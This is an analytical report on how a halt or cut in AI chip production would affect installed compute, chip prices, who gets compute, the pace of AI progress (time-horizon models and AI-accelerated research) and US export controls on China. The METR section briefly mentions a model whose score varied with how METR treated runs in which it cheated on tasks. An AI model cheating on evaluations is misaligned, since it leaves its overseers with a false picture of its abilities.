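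Companies can commit early only while they are confident about demand several years ahead, and a disappointing year for AI revenue could make them cautious again. ASML's shortfall for 2027 and 2028 comes partly from decisions that the company, its suppliers and its customers made before they expected so much demand, including not placing orders in time. More money now will mostly buy machines for later years.

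## What a production cut does to the stock of installed chips

If chip production halted, AI companies would keep the compute they already had but lose the growth they had planned. How much they lose depends mainly on how long the cut lasts and whether chipmakers can keep adding capacity in the meantime.

### How much compute exists

Epoch AI counts compute in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of 17.1 million. If installation took one or two quarters, probably only 12 to 16 million of Epoch AI's 20 million were running at the end of the year.

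The total tripled in 2025 and has since grown a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate the total would be about 50 million by the end of 2026, with perhaps 30 to 40 million running. These numbers are rough, because the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of two.

The nine-month doubling time for sales is based on growth since 2024. Epoch AI's older estimate of seven months covers the years since 2022, including the surge of 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales include its Rubin chips.

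### A two-year cut

The stock of chips changes each month by the new chips installed minus the old ones retired. If the stock doubles every nine months, the new chips in a month amount to

0.693 ÷ 9 ≈ 7.7% of the stock,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose a shock cuts the flow of new chips to 10% of its level on that day and holds it there for two years, and that nobody retires any chips. The stock then grows to

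1 + 0.1 × 0.077 × 24 ≈ 1.18 times its starting size.

On trend, the installed stock would double every nine months and grow by a factor of 2^(24/9) ≈ 6.35 in two years. With the production cut, it would grow by a factor of 1.18, which normally takes 2.2 months, so the world would be about 22 months behind trend. A stock of 50 million H100 equivalents would grow to about 59 million instead of almost 320 million.

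Global supply of new chips would be under 5 million H100 equivalents a year. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre to hold 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Filling it would take more than nine months of global output.

With the older seven-month doubling time, the stock would grow to 1.24 times its starting size instead of 10.8 times. The shortfall in chips is much larger, but the delay is still about 22 months, because two years of output at a tenth of the old rate equals 2.4 months of output at the full rate, however fast the stock was growing before. The estimated delay therefore depends less on the assumed doubling time than the estimated shortfall does.

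### Smaller and shorter cuts

The same calculation works for milder shocks. The table assumes a nine-month doubling time and no retirements, and it measures output in compute.

| Output after the shock begins | Stock after two years (start = 1) | Months behind trend |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on trend | 6.35 | 0 |
| Stops for three months, then returns to trend | 6.09 | 0.5 |
| Stops for three months, then grows from where it stopped | 5.04 | 3 |
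| 30% below trend, but still growing | 4.74 | 3.8 |
| Flat at the level of the first day | 2.85 | 10.4 |
| Flat at 30% below that level | 2.29 | 13.2 |
| Flat at 90% below that level | 1.18 | 21.8 |

Freezing output for two years causes a delay of more than ten months, and also cutting output by 30% adds less than three months. If output falls 30% below trend but keeps growing at the usual rate, the delay never exceeds 4.6 months, even if output never returns to trend. An event that stops companies from building and equipping new fabs can therefore cause a longer delay than one that destroys a third of the existing fabs.

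Better designs would recover some of the loss. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. If chipmakers produced 30% fewer chips than on the first day but kept up that rate of improvement, the delay after two years would be about 9 months instead of 13. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because part of the improvement comes from putting more silicon in each accelerator, and silicon would be scarce.

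### Catching up

A three-month halt prevents the production of chips equal to 26% of the starting stock. If new machines and fabs kept arriving during the halt, output could return to trend as soon as it ended. The missing chips would then become a smaller share of the total as the stock grew. The stock would be 10% below trend one year after the halt began and 4% below after two years.

Chipmakers would have to produce more than the trend to close the gap completely. If they produced 10% above it, they would make up the loss a little over 14 months after the restart. Even that would be hard for TSMC, because its 3 nm lines are already full.

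If output returned to its pre-shock trend after the two-year cut, the stock of installed chips would be only about five months behind within a year. But output would have to jump to more than six times its pre-shock level, which is possible only if companies had kept building fabs elsewhere during the cut. If output restarted at its pre-shock level and grew from there, the delay would slowly lengthen towards 24 months.

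### Chips already on the way

Compute in use could keep growing for half a year or more after the factories stopped, because chips already in production could still be delivered. If TSMC finished all the wafers in production, the next six months of deliveries would raise the total stock by almost 60%. The ten weeks' worth of chips that had already left the fab would alone add about 19%. Buyers would also have chips they had received but not yet installed.

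These chips delay the loss but don't reduce it, because the production lines have to fill up again after a restart. The loss would be larger if the fabs also lost the wafers in production. A three-month closure would then interrupt deliveries for six to seven months, because the first new wafers would take another three to four months to make.

Buyers who see a disruption coming can build up stocks. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM supply went to uses other than the accelerators that Epoch AI tracks, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of American export controls. A stock of memory is useful only to a company that can still get logic dies and packaging. Finished accelerators would help more, but in a chronic shortage few companies have any to spare, except those whose chips are still waiting for a data centre with enough power.

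### How long old chips last

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals because they hardly matter at current growth rates, but they would matter if growth stopped. Companies had bought about 20 million of the end-2026 stock of roughly 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and fewer than 2 million by the end of 2023. If the two-year cut began at the end of 2026 and chips lasted five years, owners would retire fewer than 2 million by the end of 2028, and the stock would still grow by about 15%. If chips lasted only three years, owners would retire nearly all of the 20 million, and the stock would shrink by almost a fifth.

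The investor Michael Burry has argued that AI chips have a useful life of three years or less, and accuses technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming a longer one. The usual argument for such a short life is that better chips soon make old ones uneconomic to run, which would not happen if no better chips arrived. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years (with a range of 2.3 to 4.5) between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. That figure also depends on the arrival of better chips, because it reflects how quickly companies move to newer ones, and the old chips stay in wide use afterwards.

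In a shock, owners would probably run their chips until they broke. With output at 10% of its old level, new chips would equal about 9% of the starting stock each year, so the stock would shrink only if more chips than that failed each year. Failures might well rise, because spare parts come largely from the same supply chain, and operators who now replace a faulty board with a spare would have to take one from another server.

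### What happens to prices

Rental prices in 2026 show on a small scale what a production cut could do to the value of installed chips. Patel estimated that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy, spread over five years. It rented for around $2 an hour in 2024. He estimated that the price would fall to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027 if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, because each generation does the same work more cheaply. Instead, some AI labs agreed in early 2026 to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two to three years.

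Rental prices kept rising after that. On the trading platform Ornn, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, 22% more than a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The price depends heavily on how it is measured. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips have become more expensive too. The B200 was at $6.75 on Ornn in September and $9.52 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), though the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

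Patel attributes the rise to better models, which have increased the value of the work a chip can do. When nobody can buy enough new chips, the rent on an old one depends on that value. An H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, and the text is better.

An H100 rented out constantly at $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000 a year before costs. Epoch AI puts its average purchase price at $25,000. Used chips that can earn this much would be expensive, and after a shock they might well cost more than they did new. High prices would also tempt owners to bring retired chips such as A100s back into service, but this would add little because all the chips sold before 2024 make up less than 4% of total compute.

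### Moving compute from customers to research

AI companies could protect their research for a while by serving customers less, but the gain would come only once. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research (including training), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it moved half of its serving compute to research, its research compute would rise by 50%. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year, so this would replace about three and a half months of growth. Moving all of it would replace six months, but would leave the company without a product to sell.

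The leading developers could also take compute from other users. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, probably less than half of what was running. The rest did work such as choosing which advertisements and social media posts to show people, or running smaller developers' models. The five could have doubled their compute, or slightly more than doubled it, by outbidding or displacing all those users.

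The later a shock comes, the less the largest AI developers can make up by taking compute from others, because their own share of the total is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the total. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

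Counting the lost chips in H100 equivalents understates the effect on customers. Recent accelerators have improved most in memory and in communication between chips, which matter a great deal for AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Companies that moved chips from serving customers to research would be reducing a capacity that had just stopped growing.

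### Who would be served first

At first, existing contracts would largely determine who gets chips. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out more than 98% of its compute for terms of more than three years, Patel says. Customers on long contracts would keep their chips at the old price. Those on short contracts would have to bid again at each renewal, and in early 2026 the leading labs were already outbidding them for H100s.

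Companies that own their chips are in an even stronger position. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. As rental contracts ran out, they could keep the chips for their own models or rent them to the highest bidder. They would probably also get new chips first, because four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Epoch AI reports, and Nvidia has a strong incentive to keep them. Universities, start-ups and smaller cloud companies would probably wait longest, unless governments set other priorities.

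Even a leading developer with its own chips might rent them to a competitor. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic had been cautious about buying compute and ran short when its revenue grew quickly, while xAI could earn more by renting the chips out than by using them itself. In a much deeper shortage, more owners would face the same choice, and compute would tend to move to the few developers with the most revenue.

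## How much AI progress slows when computing power grows more slowly

A two-year cut in chip output could leave the world's compute almost two years behind trend. AI would probably fall behind by less, because developers also find methods that produce better models from the same chips, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Researchers disagree about how much a chip shortage would slow this progress, since developers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need compute.

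*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how AI progress depends on growth in computing power. In the model, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of AI ability. If compute stopped growing for two years, AI would fall about 15 to 18 months behind trend, according to the model. This estimate assumes that compute limits AI research as much as it did until 2025. AI systems have since taken over a growing part of that research, and they may be able to make up for some of the missing chips.

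### A model of compute and AI ability

The model measures ability by time horizon, a metric developed at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives AI models software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An AI model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

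In the model, time horizon (Y) depends on training compute (C) multiplied by the quality of the methods (A):

Y = F(A × C).

If a new method gives the same result with half the compute, A has doubled. The product A × C is called effective compute.

Methods improve through experiments, according to an equation that economists also use for research in general:

rate of change of A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ.

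Here k is a constant and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ describes how strongly the pace of discovery depends on E. If λ is 1, doubling the compute doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the compute. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, k × E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate rises with compute but falls as methods improve, because the easy improvements have already been made. When compute grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as E.

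Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model that is possible only if 1% more effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

Everything on the right except the growth of compute is constant, so time horizon grows in proportion to it.

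Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37%. Doubling all research compute lengthens it by 85% once the extra compute has led to better methods. For the time horizon to double every seven months, research compute must grow about 3.8-fold a year while methods improve about 3.6-fold. The paper's estimate of algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, but its 95% interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold.

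### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same methods but differ in size. If γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

The plot had 30 points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. Most of the time horizons were inferred from scores on other tests. After allowing each combination of family and test its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

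The line flattened slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. The researchers therefore replaced the compute each model had used with the smallest amount that could have produced the same result, which raised R² to 0.949.

They don't consider this decisive, because it rests on only two families and some flattening remained. A curve that bends fits a little better, with an R² of 0.972, and predicts a longer delay. If each increase in compute yields less progress than the one before, a slowdown delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

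The test is also limited to showing how ability rises with training compute when methods stay the same. It provides no evidence for the model's assumption that better methods come from experimental compute, which is the part of the model that matters most in a chip shortage.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's planned compute spending up to 2030, which The Information had reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these plans, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

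Models would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. The paper calls the scenario primarily illustrative. Its slowdown comes from spending plans, but a chip shortage would have the same effect in the model.

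For example, going from 16-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) takes 3.4 doublings in task length (log₂(167 ÷ 16)). At seven months per doubling, that is about 24 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to about 47 months, a delay of about two years.

The figure of 47 months is somewhat too high for a sudden slowdown, because it assumes that progress in methods slows as soon as compute growth does. In the equation for A, progress in methods slows gradually. Solving the equation in full gives about 42 months if λ is 1 and 39 if λ is 0.5, so the delay is 15 to 18 months instead of 23.

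### What METR has measured since

Time horizons have grown faster than the paper assumed. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and found that time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period, but every 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. At the pace since 2023, going from 16-hour to one-month tasks would take about 15 months, or 29 if the growth rate halves.

Individual models advanced even faster. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The older trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If time horizons doubled every 4.3 months from Opus 4.6's level, models would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027, about two years before the paper's date for an uninterrupted trend.

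That date is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The measure had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its ability, though the results were consistent with roughly on-trend progress. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), described such abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

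Growth rates are more reliable than the time horizons themselves, which is an advantage for a model based on growth rates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

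But past growth may be a poor guide to future growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Whitfill and colleagues estimated their trend partly from growth in this easier range.

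The acceleration in AI progress also fits poorly with a model that assumes constant growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to 2024, when an index of many tests began to rise 90% faster and time horizons began to grow 40% faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Both studies link it to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores.

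Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January figures, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending. If that is right, the fast trend since 2023 included a one-off gain, and further progress would again depend on the growth of total compute.

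Even a correct forecast of time horizon would be a poor guide to ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most research lacks.

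### Progress with flat compute

After a severe shock, a developer's compute would hardly grow at all. With experimental compute fixed, the equation for A has the solution

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + λgt)^(0.95/λ),

where A₀ is the starting value, t is the time in years and 0.95 is λ/β. The number g is the continuous growth rate of compute before the shock. It is 1.34 for growth of 3.8-fold a year (the natural logarithm of 3.8). Time horizon grows as A to the power 0.454.

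Time horizon would immediately grow more slowly because training compute had stopped growing. Its doubling time would rise from 7 months to about 14, then keep rising as improvements became harder to find with the same number of experiments. The growth rate of A would halve after 9 months if λ is 1, and after 18 months if λ is 0.5.

Whitfill and colleagues give the ratio λ/β but no value for λ, so the table shows three possible values.

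| λ | Faster discovery from doubling experimental compute | Time horizon after two flat years (start = 1) | Months behind trend | Time from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 | 18 | about 170 years |
| 0.5 | 41% | 2.1 | 17 | 21 years |
| 0.25 | 19% | 2.4 | 15 | 9 years |
| No shock | | 10.8 | 0 | 2 years |

The choice of λ makes little difference over two years but a very large one over longer periods, so the figure of 170 years is not a reliable forecast. The model can roughly estimate the delay from a two-year freeze, but it is almost useless for a permanent one.

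A real shock would probably be slightly milder. If chip output continued at a tenth of its old rate, the delay would be about a month shorter. The five largest developers could also double their compute by displacing other users, which would make up for about six months of growth.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of international agreements to pause AI development, also uses the middle value of λ, which means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Gan chose the value as an illustration, so it isn't separate evidence for that row of the table. The study does show that progress can be delayed for a long time even when returns to compute diminish strongly. At that value, a developer that loses three-quarters of its research compute would still progress at half speed, but one whose compute stops growing loses the increases that had kept progress going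 as ideas became harder to find.

### How far better methods depend on compute

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a post by the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

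Training a model with 10²⁶ operations is a small job for a modern data centre. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If the 300,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, ran at 40% of that speed, they would do 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. A halt in chip deliveries therefore wouldn't stop Anthropic from training such models, but it would limit the experiments before training and the number of customers the finished model could serve.

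Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both of Kaplan's claims can be true if better methods come largely from experiments, which require compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, methods contribute almost half of the growth in effective compute, but all of that improvement depends on experimental compute. We therefore can't infer from Kaplan's statement about the past contribution of algorithmic progress how fast methods would have improved with fewer chips.

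A shock would still slow progress less at first if algorithms accounted for more of that progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before METR's autumn studies, guesses that they account for 60% to 80%. If so, a freeze in training compute would at first slow progress by 20% to 40%, instead of by half. Progress would then slow further if researchers could not run more experiments.

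Developers could also enlarge their main training runs by running fewer experiments. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of research compute, so a developer could double its training compute by giving up about a ninth of its experiments. In the model, this lengthens the time horizon by 37%, or about three months of progress, but a developer can't repeat it many times. If the developer used the extra compute to train a larger model, that model would also need more chips to serve each customer while chips were scarce.

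Some improvements in methods may help only when computing power is growing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

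This is much slower than the 3.5-fold a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. The small models leave out companies' secret methods and anything done after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But many methods also help large models more than small ones. To that extent, part of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from using each method in ever larger training runs, and that part would disappear if training compute stayed flat.

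Recent data from OpenAI suggest that methods are improving faster. OpenAI published log perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that this measure has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. Growth in the world's compute did not speed up nearly that much, so chip supply alone can't explain the change. But OpenAI may also have put more of its compute into pretraining, and the data don't separate the effect of that from the effects of better methods or better text.

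### When AI does the research

The most direct evidence on AI research comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 with access to internal data and staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration in the following year.

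If that is right, AI can speed up progress without a matching increase in training compute. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't check whether METR considered a shortage of chips.

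Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gave AI too much of the credit. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, and the company gains by giving them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labour includes the work of AI. After allowing for the growth in research compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

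The formula also shows how much AI labour it would take to replace missing chips. If research compute stays flat in a year when it would have quadrupled, AI labour must grow by an extra factor of 4^(0.45/0.55), or about 3.1, to keep software progress at the same pace. The developer needs this increase on top of the growth in AI labour that would have happened anyway, and needs the same extra factor again the next year.

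An increase of that size no longer looks impossible. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress has probably required AI to multiply research labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the multiple at about 12. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

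AI could also reduce the compute that each discovery needs by choosing better experiments. If it made all of a developer's experiments twice as efficient, that would be equivalent to doubling the developer's experimental compute, or about six months of growth at 3.8-fold a year. The gain would not extend to training compute. Some methods also show a benefit only at large scale, so developers would still have to test them at that scale.

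The strongest challenge to the forecasts of long delays is the possibility of a software-only intelligence explosion. AI systems would improve the methods, better methods would yield more capable AI researchers, and progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out in their main model by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to research. In a variant with human researchers, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But in that variant the research staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than AI labour has grown.

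Whether a software intelligence explosion could happen depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next, and fades if r is below 1.

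Whitfill and colleagues' figures for OpenAI give an r of 0.95, very close to the threshold, but this assumes that labour and compute grow together. If compute is fixed, r has to be multiplied by labour's weight in research, which they estimate at 0.67, and it falls to about 0.64. An explosion would then require AI research labour to grow by at least 1.6% for every 1% improvement in methods. That is conceivable, because better methods let a company run more copies of a model on the same chips and make each copy more capable.

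Methods that work best at large scale lower r further. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In a hypothetical example, a gain that a company measures as threefold would have been 2.5-fold at constant compute, which would lower r by about a sixth.

Even at the threshold, a two-year freeze would delay progress by about a year. Methods would keep improving at their old rate, but training compute would add nothing to progress. Well above the threshold, the delay would depend mainly on when the freeze began. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive between when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In that model, the transition takes 18 months if compute doubles every six months and about 32 months if compute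 stays flat from the start. A freeze that began halfway through the rise in capability would add only about a week, because AI would already be doing research so quickly.

A chip shock in the next year or two would therefore probably delay AI more than the same shock would after AI had taken over most research. The doubling of Anthropic's pace is a good reason to think the delay would be shorter than Whitfill and colleagues imply, but it isn't enough to dismiss the delay, because the pace doubled while research compute was growing quickly.

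### Chip shortages at American developers

American developers have limited or delayed their products for lack of chips several times since 2023. In November 2023 OpenAI stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for about a month because demand exceeded its capacity. In October 2024 Sam Altman told users on Reddit that the company had to make hard decisions about how to divide its compute and couldn't release as many things at once as it wanted.

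In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Altman wrote on X that the company had run out of GPUs and would add tens of thousands the following week. Plus subscribers got the model about a week later. In March OpenAI limited the use of a popular new image generator, again because it was short of GPUs, and Altman soon warned that other releases would be late.

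These delays affected customers' access to products OpenAI had already built, and the delays with known dates lasted between a week and a month. They are good evidence that a chip shortage quickly limits use. They are weaker evidence about research, because companies rarely announce the experiments they had no chips to run. Altman came closest in 2024, but he did not say how long the delay was.

Anthropic's shortage in 2026 shows how customers and research compete for chips. Dylan Patel estimated that the company had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of compute early that year. If its monthly revenue kept rising at the same rate, it would need about four more gigawatts within ten months to serve customers, even if it added none for research. It had to turn to suppliers it would previously have avoided and pay more than if it had ordered early. Patel still expected it to reach five or six gigawatts by the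 end of the year.

Anthropic's models improved quickly during that shortage, so a compute shortage does not by itself stop progress. But the company was still adding chips, and Tadepalli attributes much of its acceleration to greater research compute. Anthropic's experience is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if research compute stayed flat. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, which would make it easier to see when a shortage cuts into research.

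All these shortages also happened while the world's supply of chips was growing fast. OpenAI could ration GPT-4.5 for a week because tens of thousands of GPUs were about to arrive. After a long halt in production, a developer would have no new chips on the way, and any chips it used to serve customers would be unavailable for research.

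## What restricted chip supply has cost Chinese AI developers

The United States has restricted Chinese companies' access to AI chips since October 2022. These controls are the closest real example of a cut in AI developers' chip supply. Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, and several have delayed models. But their best models have usually been less than a year behind the American ones, so the controls have probably slowed their progress by months so far.

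The cut in chip supply was only partial, and Chinese developers got around it by renting chips abroad, buying smuggled ones and training their models on the outputs of American models. A worldwide shortage would leave developers everywhere with fewer such options.

### Controls on chips and memory

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, and it followed letters that had limited Nvidia's and AMD's exports since late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Nvidia then designed weaker chips for China. Its H800 calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS also restricted the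 H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the much slower H20.

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM and more chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to buy American technology (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The HBM controls took effect only at the end of that month, and buyers stocked up before then. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone, for about $1.4 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments could have supplied almost 900,000 accelerators.

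The rules on Nvidia's sales then changed several times. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials, however, discouraged companies from buying the chip. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, after previously refusing almost all of them, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers had to send the chips for independent testing in the United States and certify that American customers had enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume.

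### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Since November 2023 they had needed a licence even for chips bound for their own subsidiaries abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But Chinese developers could use chips over the internet if a Malaysian or Singaporean company owned them. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

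A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this trade. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as bringing the limits on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 8-bit operations it is

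1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. For Nvidia's newer B200 it is about 330 chips.

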